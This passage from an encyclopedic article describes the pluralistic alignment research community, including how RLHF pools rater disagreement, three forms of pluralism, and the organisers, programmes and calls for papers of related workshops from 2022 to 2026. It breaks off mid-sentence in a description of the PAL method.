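# Workshops, venues and research groups that built the pluralistic alignment community

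## Pluralistic alignment and what a research workshop does

Pluralistic alignment is research on designing and training AI systems to serve people with differing and conflicting values. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It starts from the objection that developers train these models toward one set of preferences, although the people who use them do not share one. A research community formed around that objection between 2022 and 2026, in good part through workshops attached to academic conferences. "The community" here means the people who organised, spoke at or published in those workshops. This definition leaves out some people who work on the subject, but anyone can check who belongs.

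### How training on ratings treats disagreement

The community defined itself against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. First, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. They then show raters two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

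Disagreement drops out at the second stage. The usual statistical model of a rater's choice is

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and σ turns any number into a probability (equal rewards give one half). No term in the formula stands for the rater. If two people choose differently because they want different things, the fit treats them exactly as it would treat one person clicking carelessly, and it settles on the single score per answer that best accounts for everybody's clicks.

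The third stage can then make a majority much larger than it was. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the result for two competing answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the optimal model gives it with a probability proportional to

π_ref × p^(1/β)

where π_ref is the answer's probability before this stage and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises popular support to the tenth power or higher. At β = 0.1, an 80 to 20 split among raters turns a model that began undecided into one that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

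Suppose, for example, that a city is deciding whether to expand its car-free streets and has two equally large groups of residents, one in the centre and one in the suburbs. In the centre, 80% favour the plan, compared with 20% in the suburbs. Each rater prefers the answer that matches their own view. If the developers recruit equally from both groups, the raters split evenly and the two answers get equal rewards, so a model that backed the plan 70% of the time before training still does so afterwards. If 60% of the raters live in the centre instead, 56% of all raters favour the plan, and by the same formula a model that initially backed the plan half the time now backs it about 92% of the time. The reward doesn't show in either case that the two groups lean four to one in opposite directions.

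Researchers often simplify RLHF by saying that it "averages" preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method combines differing raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds that, for linear preferences and normally distributed data, the result is a weighted mean of what people want, with less weight for people with strong preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of pooling differing preferences is neutral between values. It appeals to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting rules, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to RLHF. This broader claim is therefore an analogy, though the Borda result gives it some support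 by showing that the standard method applies a voting rule even if nobody chose one.

Pooling can also be defended, because some disagreement is noise. Slocum and colleagues accept that this was probably true of much of the disagreement in the dataset they used for their experiments, where raters disagreed 37% of the time. If so, leaning toward the majority cleans up the data. A system that can take only one action also has to settle on one even when people disagree. Liu and colleagues treat pooling as a prior choice about what to estimate, which could be an average preference, a subgroup's preference, one person's, or a compromise that holds up across groups. Newer training methods do not remove that choice. Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge, which leaves open whose judgments the judge imitates. Others reward only answers that a program can check, which works for mathematics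 and code but hardly for questions such as car-free streets.

### Three meanings of pluralism

The community's working definitions come from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), whose position paper *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* separates three forms.

Overton pluralism means that a model's answer covers the whole range of reasonable views on a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The set of reasonable answers is called the Overton window, and the model can present it as several answers or as one that combines them. On the car-free streets, it would set out the case for broad expansion, the case for expansion with exemptions, and the case for leaving access as it is. Residents of the centre and the suburbs would get the same answer, because both sides have real support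 in both places. The difficulty is deciding which answers are reasonable, since a badly drawn window can give fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully takes on a stated perspective, value or group's view when asked. Formally, for any attribute a in a set A of permitted attributes, the response to question x must be consistent with a or follow from it. A user might ask for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, and the model would reason from that priority throughout. If a user asks how the suburbs see the plan, an answer that presents "the suburban view" as opposition leaves out the one suburban resident in five who favours it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that attributes that are too broad can lead to this kind of stereotyping.

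Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers occur in the same proportions as in a stated population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give that answer. Over a thousand runs on behalf of the whole city, the model would back the plan about 500 times; on behalf of the suburbs, about 200 times. Anyone who asks only once sees a single opinion, so the form suits simulated surveys better than advice. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless developers first restrict the range of answers.

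The letter g stands for the human reference, the people whose judgments define success for a system that claims to be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani's review, the source of the street question and the 80 and 20 per cent figures, shows how the choice of reference can change a model's score. A model that gets both groups backwards, assigning 20 per cent support to the centre and 80 per cent to the suburbs, is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group but perfect for the whole city, since the total is still 50 to 50. This error is hypothetical, but the gap in reporting that could hide it is common. Only 29 of the 70 works in the review stated both a pluralistic objective and a human reference grounded in data. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is not even clear which population the reference should be.

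### How a workshop comes about

Researchers therefore have to choose which form to pursue and whose judgments to measure it against, and they base these choices partly on what they expect their colleagues to discuss. In machine learning, much of that discussion takes place at conferences. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Each hosts workshops alongside its main programme, which are one-day meetings on a single theme with invited talks, panels and posters. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) lists community-building as one purpose of these workshops, along with clarifying the essential questions of a subfield.

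A workshop begins as a proposal from a group of researchers. It sets out the topic, the timetable and the invited speakers, who have preferably already agreed to take part. ICML allows two pages and NeurIPS three, plus details of the organisers, and in 2026 both limited the organising team to eight people.

The conference then rejects most proposals. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, report that they accepted 56 of 204 proposals after 189 reviewers assessed them. They turned away strong proposals on language models to keep a balance among research areas. ICML 2026 accepted a smaller share, 44 of 247, according to Neu and Paquette (2026) in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. They made the selection themselves, without outside reviewers, and admit that the last cuts, from about 70 proposals they considered excellent, reflected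 "our personal taste as scientists". Both conferences accepted a workshop on pluralistic alignment. The NeurIPS 2026 chairs accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026).

The criteria for selecting workshops matter when judging who set the community's agenda. ICML's 2026 call for workshops listed fit with the conference first, meaning a connection to the papers and workshops ICML already hosts, and the chairs ruled out topics whose relevance to that audience was unclear. A pluralism workshop, even one with philosophers as speakers, therefore had to persuade the chairs that it mattered to a machine-learning audience. The chairs also preferred first or second editions to long-running series, which gives new groups a chance and makes it harder for one team to hold a venue for years.

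Once a workshop is accepted, its organisers publish a call for papers, recruit reviewers and choose what to present. The papers are short. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) invited submissions of four to eight pages and promised each at least three reviewers, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. Workshop papers are also usually non-archival, as they are at all NeurIPS workshops, which means that authors present them without formally publishing them and can submit them elsewhere. Some workshops on language technology let authors choose whether their papers are archival. The PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) offers this choice, as does the *Call for Papers* of PlurVA-LLM, another 2026 workshop on plural values. A list of non-archival papers is good evidence of what people were working on in a given year, but weaker evidence that the results held up.

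Organisers shape a workshop by writing the call for papers, inviting the speakers and running the reviewing. The 2026 call sorted its suggested topics under philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction (HCI, the study and design of how people use computing systems), social sciences, policy studies and applications. The conferences limit organisers' influence somewhat. Under *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026), organisers may not give talks at their own workshop or submit papers to it, and their doctoral students and postdocs may not submit either. High demand limited that influence further at the 2026 pluralism workshop, which received so many submissions that it required each one to supply an author as a reviewer, so submitters did part of the judging.

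Workshop organisers mostly don't control funding, data or models, so they choose among projects that others have already funded. NeurIPS and ICML provide a room, microphones, streaming and five free registrations per workshop. Neither pays for speakers to travel, although some workshops have raised outside money for it. The 2026 pluralism workshop's call was open for about seven weeks, from 22 March to 8 May, which is enough time to write up a project but not to run a study like PRISM, a 2024 dataset on what people want from language models. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that PRISM drew on 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

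The community's composition may matter more than any single programme, and it can shape the research agenda in several ways. Researchers from different disciplines accept different kinds of results, so a computer scientist may want a benchmark score where a political theorist wants a justification. Their institutions affect which models and data they can use. The country they work in affects which languages and publics they know, and whether they can get a visa for a meeting held in person. Money pays for raters, computing time and travel. Any of these could have influenced the work, but a match between who took part and what they studied does not prove it, because people also join a field when they already like its questions.

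### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- 2022: OpenAI researchers publish InstructGPT, a landmark in the use of RLHF on language models.
- 2023: Santurkar and colleagues release OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with survey responses by demographic group.
- December 2023: *Distributional Preference Learning* links RLHF to the Borda count.
- 2024: Sorensen and colleagues present the three forms of pluralism at ICML in Vienna.
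- 2024: Kirk and colleagues publish the PRISM dataset.
- 14 December 2024: The first Pluralistic Alignment Workshop meets at NeurIPS in Vancouver, with NeurIPS's *Poster Session* page recording the date.
- 19–20 May 2025: Detroit hosts a workshop on social choice theory (the mathematics of combining preferences) and AI, following Holliday (2024), in *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25*.
- 11 July 2026: ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* meets in Seoul.
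- 24–29 October 2026: EMNLP, a language-technology conference in Budapest, is due to host the PANDORA workshop.

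## The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop in Vancouver (2024) and Seoul (2026)

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop has had two editions. The first was part of NeurIPS in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. The organisers scheduled the second for 11 July 2026 at the COEX convention centre in Seoul, during ICML. No edition ran in between, since ICML lists the Seoul meeting as the "Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop". The listing doesn't explain the gap. The organisers may not have applied anywhere in 2025, or a conference may have rejected their proposal, as conferences do with most proposals.

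### The day in Vancouver

At least three people gave keynote talks in Vancouver, none of them known mainly for training language models. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in AI. NeurIPS's *Keynote Talk* entry lists her talk from 2:15 to 3:00 p.m. Michael Bernstein, who has a separate NeurIPS entry, *Keynote Talk* (2024), works on human-computer interaction at Stanford. Neither entry gives the talk's title.

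The third speaker was Seth Lazar, a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University. His NeurIPS entry, *Keynote Talk* (2024), lists his subjects as the philosophy of computing and AI safety. His keynote was on the philosophical foundations for pluralistic alignment, according to *NeurIPS Keynote* (Stone, 2025), a notice from his laboratory.

There were probably other keynotes besides Mitchell's. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page lists nine start times between 9:00 a.m. and 4:45 p.m., and three other slots also last 45 minutes. Bernstein and Lazar probably filled two of them, and the third may have gone to a fourth keynote speaker or to paper presentations.

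At least one paper, listed by NeurIPS as *Representative Social Choice: From Learning Theory to AI Alignment* (2024), was presented as both a talk and a poster. Learning theory studies how much one can conclude from a limited sample, and social choice theory is the mathematics of combining preferences. Both apply whenever a developer consults the public about a model, because only some people answer, and only about some issues, yet the developer wants a result that holds for everyone and for questions nobody asked.

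Most authors presented at a poster session, which ran from 10:40 to 11:40 a.m. NeurIPS lists 42 groups of authors for the workshop but leaves out at least one paper, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote alone, so the organisers accepted at least 43 papers. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to learn differing preferences from comparison data. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) suggested that a system might reflect different stakeholders' values at different times.

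The team behind the roadmap, the position paper that defined Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, was well represented among the workshop's authors. Four of the 42 papers in NeurIPS's list are by Jared Moore, the roadmap's second author, or Yejin Choi, its senior author. Moore is on two and Choi is on three, with one in common. The roadmap had appeared at ICML only five months earlier.

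### Who organised the two editions

Nine people organised each edition, and four appear to have organised both. NeurIPS listed the 2024 organisers without affiliations, but the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop gave an affiliation for each organiser and speaker in 2026. The table uses the 2026 affiliations where they exist. For the four organisers who do not appear in the 2026 programme, it gives the university they were publishing from around 2024. Neither edition stated anyone's field, so the last column broadly describes what each person works on.

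| Organiser | 2024 | 2026 | Affiliation | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruyuan Wan | Yes | Yes | Pennsylvania State University | HCI and language technology |
| Maarten Sap | Yes | Yes | Carnegie Mellon University | Language technology |
| Dongyeop Kang | Yes | Yes | University of Minnesota | Language technology |
| Amy Zhang | Probably the same person | Yes | University of Washington | HCI |
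| Mitchell Gordon | Yes | No (speaker) | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | HCI |
| He He | Yes | No | New York University | Language technology |
| Caglar Gulcehre | Yes | No | EPFL, Switzerland | Machine learning |
| Mikhail Terekhov | Yes | No | EPFL, Switzerland | Machine learning |
| Moksh Jain | Yes | No | University of Montreal | Machine learning |
| JinYeong Bak | No | Yes | Sungkyunkwan University | Language technology |
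| Yohan Jo | No | Yes | Seoul National University | Language technology |
| Liwei Jiang | No | Yes | University of Washington | Language technology |
| Taylor Sorensen | No | Yes | University of Washington | Language technology |
| Kshitish Ghate | No | Yes | University of Washington | Language technology |

The entry for Amy Zhang is uncertain because two computer scientists with that name work on related subjects, one on HCI at the University of Washington and the other on reinforcement learning at the University of Texas at Austin. The Washington Zhang is the Seoul organiser, and she probably organised the 2024 workshop too, since three of her fellow organisers served both times. An Amy Zhang also co-wrote a Vancouver paper with K. J. Kevin Feng and Quan Ze Chen, who were both researchers at the University of Washington. This identifies her as the paper's author but doesn't settle who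 was on the organising committee. NeurIPS's 2026 rules bar organisers from submitting to their own workshop, and if the same rule applied in 2024, the author and the organiser must be different people.

Organisers from Sungkyunkwan University and Seoul National University joined for the second edition, possibly to provide local help for the Seoul meeting, though this is not stated on the workshop's site. In 2024, six of the nine organisers worked at universities in the United States, two in Switzerland and one in Canada. In 2026, seven worked in the United States and two in South Korea. Neither committee had a member based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and the second had none in Europe.

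The University of Washington went from one organiser to four, if Zhang is counted in both years. Taylor Sorensen, the roadmap's lead author, was one of the three newcomers, and his co-author Liwei Jiang joined with him. Mitchell Gordon, an organiser in 2024, was also a co-author of the roadmap. The people who wrote the community's working definitions therefore helped run its main meeting from the start, and had a larger role by 2026.

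That gives people connected to one department a good deal of influence over whom to invite and what to ask for, but they are only four of the nine organisers, so they cannot outvote the rest. They also do different kinds of work. Sorensen and Jiang study language models, while Zhang designs and studies online communities. Her co-authors on her Vancouver paper include Andrew Konya and Aviv Ovadya, who both work on public-input processes, in which members of the public propose, discuss or vote on rules for an AI system.

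The committee's disciplines changed more than its geography. By the table's rough classification, the first committee had three people each from machine learning, language technology and HCI, if Wan counts toward HCI. The second had seven from language technology, two from HCI and none whose main field is general machine learning. Both workshops were at general machine-learning conferences, so the venue cannot explain the change. Language technology researchers may have had the most reason to continue the workshop, because most people in the community study language models.

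All fourteen organisers work in computing, and neither committee included a philosopher, political scientist, economist or lawyer. The Seoul organisers hoped to attract people from political philosophy, social science and policy studies, but looked for them among speakers and authors, so computer scientists chose which philosophers to hear. Such committees are common for workshops at machine-learning conferences, where the people who know how to write a successful proposal tend to be regulars.

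Two further details bear on how open the committee was. The Seoul site lists nine organisers, although ICML limited organising teams to eight that year, so someone may have joined after ICML accepted the proposal. Sap and Jiang also helped organise Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, a workshop held on the same day as the Vancouver edition (NeurIPS, 2024). Sap was therefore organising two workshops that day, and Jiang came to the 2026 committee with experience of running a workshop on a closely related theme.

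### The programme announced for Seoul

The Seoul programme is known from the organisers' plans, which could have changed before the day. As of 21 June 2026, less than three weeks before the meeting, the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop had announced four speakers but listed every keynote title as "TBA".

Alice Oh, of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), combines language technology with computational social science. According to *Our invited speakers and panelists*, she collaborates with social scientists on political science, education and history, using texts from legislative bills to personal conversations. Of the four speakers, she came closest to representing the social sciences, though her post is in a school of computing.

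Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contributed *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) to the Vancouver workshop. In it, she asked who has the authority to decide which values a system adopts, and warned of "value-washing". The organisers later invited her as a keynote speaker, so they were evidently willing to include critics of the field's methods.

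Mitchell Gordon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, previously an organiser, became a speaker. Under NeurIPS's current rules he could not have held both roles in the same year. The fourth speaker was Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, who works on measuring and aligning the values of language models.

Each edition had one known keynote speaker from philosophy (Lazar in 2024, Kasirzadeh in 2026) and one from HCI (Bernstein in 2024, Gordon in 2026). Two of the four keynote speakers in Seoul came from Asian institutions, and one of the four worked for a company. The three known keynote speakers in Vancouver included no one from a company or an Asian institution, although the full list may have been different.

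The organisers announced three panellists: Jenny Ni of Google, Naman Goyal of Google DeepMind and Wei Xu of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They expected some of the invited speakers to join the panel and were still inviting others. They promised several panel discussions in the website's introduction but scheduled only one, from 2:15 to 3:00 p.m.

The rest of the day was simple:

| Part of the day | Time allotted in Seoul |
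|---|---|
| Four keynote talks | 3 hours |
| Posters, with coffee | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Panel discussion | 45 minutes |
| Opening and closing remarks | 45 minutes |
| Lunch and a morning break | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The timetable planned for Seoul had no slot for contributed talks, so authors would have presented only at their posters, whereas at least one paper's author had spoken to the whole room in Vancouver. The poster session was half an hour longer than the morning session in Vancouver, but the plan gave more of the time in front of the whole room to speakers the organisers had picked, rather than to people whose papers had passed peer review. Organisers often make this trade when they have many papers, since talks for a few authors take time from everyone else.

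### What the organisers asked for in 2026

The organisers asked for much more than new training methods. Their call for papers lists fourteen suggested topics under six headings: three each for machine learning, HCI and the social sciences, two each for philosophy and policy studies, and one for applications.

Under philosophy, the organisers invited definitions of pluralistic alignment and frameworks for it, along with work on the ethics of aligning AI with diverse values. They still treated the meaning of the term as an open question in 2026, although the roadmap's three forms had been in circulation for two years and its lead author was on the committee. An author could have used this heading to argue for a fourth form or to reject the scheme.

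The machine-learning topics are in the order a developer would meet them. The first is how to train a model pluralistically, for instance by replacing the single reward score in RLHF with something that records who prefers what. The second is how to handle disagreement among annotators, the people who label examples for a model to learn from. If three out of five annotators say a comment is insulting, developers have usually recorded a yes. Perspectivist NLP, a branch of language technology, keeps the three-to-two split as information. The third topic is how to evaluate the result, including which metrics and datasets to use. The workshop's summary also lists "multi-objective alignment", which means training toward several goals at once and deciding openly how much of one to give up for another.

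HCI researchers usually study the product a person uses rather than the model inside it. The organisers asked them how to design interactions with AI for people with different experiences and values, and how to use existing surveys of human values in the design of AI systems. These surveys provide a ready-made reference for what people value, often from nationally representative samples, but survey researchers wrote the questions for other purposes. A designer can infer little from an answer about trust in government about how a chatbot should discuss a tax cut.

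The third HCI topic is privacy, which pluralism makes harder to protect. Unlike a model that gives everyone the same answer, one that adapts to a user's values requires information about those values, which can mean inferring or storing the user's religion or politics. Steerable pluralism avoids some of this if users state a perspective each time they want one, but that is more work for them.

The social-science heading covers how a group with conflicting values reaches a consensus or combines its views without one. Political theorists would probably put this question first, but the organisers list it as a matter of "methods". They also wanted ways to measure the social impact of pluralistic AI, and asked what to do when a system represents values that offend some cultural groups. This last problem affects all three forms of pluralism. A model that faithfully presents one community's view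 of blasphemy, or of what work women should do, may insult another community that uses the same product, but if the model leaves the view out, it is no longer pluralistic on the questions where people differ most.

The call lists two topics under policy studies: laws and policies for deploying pluralistic AI, and democratic processes for building diverse values into AI systems on a broad scale. The second overlaps with the search for consensus listed under the social sciences, but differs mainly in scale and authority. A method for combining the views of fifty people in a laboratory does not settle who should run it for a whole country, or what would oblige a company to follow the outcome. None of the seven speakers and panellists announced for Seoul worked for a government, a law school or a policy institute, so coverage of these topics depended on submissions.

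The applications heading lists case studies, with hate speech and public health as examples. People from different backgrounds often disagree about whether to label a remark hateful. In public health, by contrast, people may accept the same evidence about a vaccine and still disagree about whether the state should require it. A pluralistic model then has to present the dispute over values without suggesting that the facts are equally uncertain.

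The organisers called their list of six headings non-exhaustive and welcomed any submission broadly relevant to the subject. They accepted works in progress, position papers and policy papers as well as ordinary academic papers, so a political theorist could have submitted an argument without an experiment. Submissions still had to use ICML's paper template and go through OpenReview, the website that machine-learning conferences use for reviewing. Both requirements are minor, but they are easier for people who have met them before.

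The breadth of the call is good evidence of what the organisers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the workshop discussed. Some of the six disciplines may not have submitted papers, and almost all the submissions could have been on the same three of the fourteen topics.

### Submissions, reviewing and sponsors

The organisers of the Seoul edition reported a "high volume of submissions" but gave no number. For Vancouver, there is a minimum number of accepted papers but no figure for submissions. Both acceptance rates are therefore unknown, and so is whether interest grew between the two editions, though the shortage of reviewers in 2026 suggests that there was more interest than the organisers had planned for.

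The organisers met the shortage of reviewers by adopting ICML's policy, which requires at least one author per submission to review. If 100 papers had come in and each needed three reviews, 100 author-reviewers would have had to write three apiece. The load would have been heavier if some authors had submitted several papers and volunteered only once. Submissions closed on 8 May and the organisers promised decisions by 22 May, so reviewing and final selection had to fit into two weeks.

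The rule also affects who reviews which papers, because much of the reviewing falls to people who submitted. A workshop that invites its reviewers can look for a few political philosophers to read the papers on political philosophy. If most submissions here came from computer scientists, a philosophy paper would probably have had at least one computer scientist as a reviewer, and perhaps three. The organisers could correct for this when they assigned papers, and they may also have recruited other reviewers. Having authors review work outside their own discipline can also help a field that wants to bring disciplines together, though two weeks gives them little time to learn how.

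Accepted authors had until 10 June to finish their papers, and the Seoul workshop was seven weeks after the acceptance decision. The organisers planned to post all accepted papers on the workshop's website.

Neither edition has a usable list of sponsors. In June 2026 the workshop's site had a heading for sponsors but no names in the text beneath it, and the NeurIPS listing for 2024 includes none. Employees of Microsoft, Google and Google DeepMind were on the Seoul programme, but that does not show that any of the three companies funded the workshop, because companies routinely send researchers to speak at workshops they do not fund.

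## Other workshops that carried the work, 2022 to 2026

Ten other workshops or series took up related subjects between 2022 and 2026, and the oldest began two and a half years before the Vancouver meeting. Their organisers came from different disciplines and mostly began with different concerns. For instance, language-technology researchers objected to datasets that allow only one correct label per example, while social choice theorists wanted to know how a developer should combine people's preferences.

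### Perspectivist NLP, from 2022

NLPerspectives first met in Marseille on 20 June 2022, at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC). In *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2022) objected to "ground truth", the single correct label that a dataset gives for each example. They wrote that several points of view may be equally valid on tasks such as detecting abuse, and that assuming one truth can erase minority voices. Three of the five organisers worked on language technology at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, and the other two did so at Italian institutions.

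They wanted a shared repository of datasets that keep each annotator's label separate. Nobody can recover the minority's labels once a dataset's publisher has kept only the majority's. The 14 papers included one by Biester, Sharma and colleagues on the effects of annotators' gender, and one by Bizzoni, Lassen and colleagues on how far perspectivism should go in predicting literary quality.

The Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP (NLPerspectives) has met every year since. Its entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, records the second edition but not the number of papers. The workshop announced 22 papers for its third edition (NLPerspectives, 2024) and lists 18 for its fifth (NLPerspectives).

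| Edition | Host conference | Date | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | LREC | 20 June 2022 | 14 |
| Second | European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) | 30 September 2023 | Unknown |
| Third | LREC-COLING | 21 May 2024 | 22 |
| Fourth | EMNLP | 8 November 2025 | 14, plus 9 competition entries |
| Fifth | LREC | 12 May 2026 | 18 |

The competition in the fourth edition was a shared task, in which every team works on the same data and is scored the same way. *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2025) added it to test methods that learn from annotators' disagreements, on tasks such as recognising irony. Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, who were lead and senior author on the roadmap, entered a method that learns from examples of a rater's labels.

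Their entry is one of the few visible links between NLPerspectives and the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop. None of the ten people who organised the first, second or fourth edition of NLPerspectives, or edited its proceedings, served on the alignment workshop's committee in Vancouver or Seoul. Perspectivist researchers mostly worked on classifiers, which sort text into categories, while the roadmap mostly concerned chatbots. That difference has narrowed. The *Call for Papers* for the fifth edition of NLPerspectives cites 2024 work by Sorensen and colleagues, and one of the accepted papers, by Dinic and Ljubešić, measures how well language models cover the range of perspectives on Serbian politics and society, which is close to the roadmap's idea of Overton pluralism.

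The proceedings of the fifth edition are already public, according to NLPerspectives' *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2026). A partnership between the University of Turin and Amazon Science partly funded the workshop.

### Moral philosophy and psychology, December 2023

A one-day workshop at NeurIPS on 15 December 2023 had much closer ties to the roadmap. In *AI meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology*, organisers Levine, Jiang and colleagues observed that AI researchers had borrowed from the study of morality only in isolated cases, such as the trolley problem. They thought many theories in philosophy and psychology were too abstract to turn into a program. Their main concern was therefore how to apply those theories to AI.

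Pluralism came up within that larger subject. The workshop's site, MP2's *AI meets Moral Philosophy and Moral Psychology* (2023), lists ten suggested questions for submissions, including which pluralistic values current AI lacks and whether alignment amplifies "monolithic voices". In one poster, Schmer-Galunder, Benkler and colleagues assessed language models for moral value pluralism and concluded in the title that the models were "not There Yet". K. J. Kevin Feng, Quan Ze Chen, Amy Zhang and others proposed guiding AI by collections of past cases, and Feng, Chen and Zhang had a paper in Vancouver a year later.

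The organisers created an unusual amount of contact between disciplines by giving a junior scholar from outside the speaker's field five minutes to comment after each invited talk. One invited speaker, the philosopher Regina Rini, planned to discuss how John Rawls's "decision procedure for ethics" could guide the collection of ethical judgments for training language models.

Philosophers had less say over which papers were accepted. MP2 lists the fields of the 32 confirmed members of its programme committee, which reviewed submissions. Eighteen worked on AI, seven on psychology, five on both, and two on philosophy. The poster numbers run to 54, so the workshop probably accepted 54 papers, although NeurIPS lists only 33 by title.

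At least four of the five organisers later worked on pluralistic alignment. Liwei Jiang, Jared Moore and Yejin Choi co-wrote the roadmap, and Jiang helped organise the Seoul workshop. Sydney Levine, a cognitive scientist who studies moral judgment, co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 poster about aligning AI together with institutions, which counts as pluralistic alignment only if the term is read broadly. Sorensen and Maarten Sap, another future organiser of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, were on the programme committee. The roadmap appeared at ICML seven months after this meeting, so its authors may already have been writing it. The workshop is good evidence of who was working together in 2023, but weak evidence that the meeting led anyone to the subject.

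### Feedback, voting and interaction, 2024 and 2025

ICML hosted a workshop on models of human feedback in 2024 and again on 18 July 2025. Its organisers questioned an earlier step in RLHF than the roadmap did. The standard formula treats a rater's choice as a noisy reading of which answer is better, but people also misread, get tired, and choose differently depending on the other options. *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, by Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues, invited machine-learning researchers to work with cognitive scientists, behavioural psychologists and economists on more realistic models of such choices. A better model of one person's errors would also help pluralistic alignment, because developers could more easily tell real disagreement from noise.

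The 2025 programme lists 68 papers, eight of them as talks, more than any single edition of NLPerspectives. Judging by the titles, which are a crude guide to content, much of it had little to do with pluralism. Six titles mention personalisation and only one mentions pluralism, that of a talk by Zhang, Milli and colleagues on the Community Alignment dataset. Other papers dealt with advertising, skin-disease images and the texture of three-dimensional objects. The organisers did give the subject prominence among the invited talks, where Natasha Jaques spoke on personalisation and pluralistic alignment.

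The series Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI) was smaller and more specialised. Its organisers were Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher. Neither edition of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop had a philosopher on its committee. The SC4AI organisers wanted to know which procedures should combine people's conflicting preferences into decisions about AI. They invited both established results from social choice theory that might matter for AI and practical tools for collecting preferences (Heitzig, 2024, *Save the date 19+20 October*). The two-day meeting was part of ECAI in Santiago de Compostela, and Heitzig reported about 40 registered participants the day before it began.

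After Detroit in May 2025, the organisers scheduled the next edition for Paris on 26 February 2026, during a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Unlike ECAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, this host focused specifically on safety and ethics. Holliday's *Call for Submissions* (2025) kept most of the 2024 topics but added approaches based on economic theory.

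Researchers in human-computer interaction built another workshop series around what they called bidirectional alignment. They argued that people and AI systems adapt to each other, so developers cannot measure what people want just once and train a model to match. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters for a year may come to prefer its style, and a later survey would record a preference that the system helped create. This problem affects all three forms of pluralism, since each needs a human reference and that reference can change.

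Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, report more than 100 submissions to their workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They also report a full session with over 100 participants at CHI 2025, the main conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). Both figures come from the organisers' proposal for another workshop, where they had reason to stress demand. The organisers said that HCI perspectives had been absent from alignment workshops, and planned a three-hour workshop at CHI in Barcelona in April 2026 to include them. The proposal lists plural values under the first of four themes, alongside human agency and cultural perspectives.

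At Carnegie Mellon University's "Values in the Loop" meeting in Pittsburgh, the organisers planned two days around new projects instead of finished papers. The first morning covered empirical research on value alignment, then deliberative democracy and social choice theory, then critical perspectives. Participants were then to pitch projects and form groups. By the second day, each group was to have a research question, a timetable, a list of people to involve and an idea of the funding it needed. A collaboration that began there would not appear in a count of workshop papers until its members published elsewhere.

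### One paper at seven workshops

Paper counts can also be too high, because one paper may appear at several workshops. PAL, the University of Wisconsin-Madison method for learning differing preferences, appeared at seven in 2024. Chen and colleagues list two at ICML and five at NeurIPS, including the ICML workshop on human feedback, the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop in Vancouver, and the workshop on socially responsible language models held the same day.

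The method explains how one paper could suit so many audiences. PAL builds on the ideal point model, which Coombs proposed in 1950 and political scientists use to study voters. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers, and prefers whichever of two answers lies closer to it. Chen and colleagues assume that people's ideal points are mixtures of a few shared prototypes:

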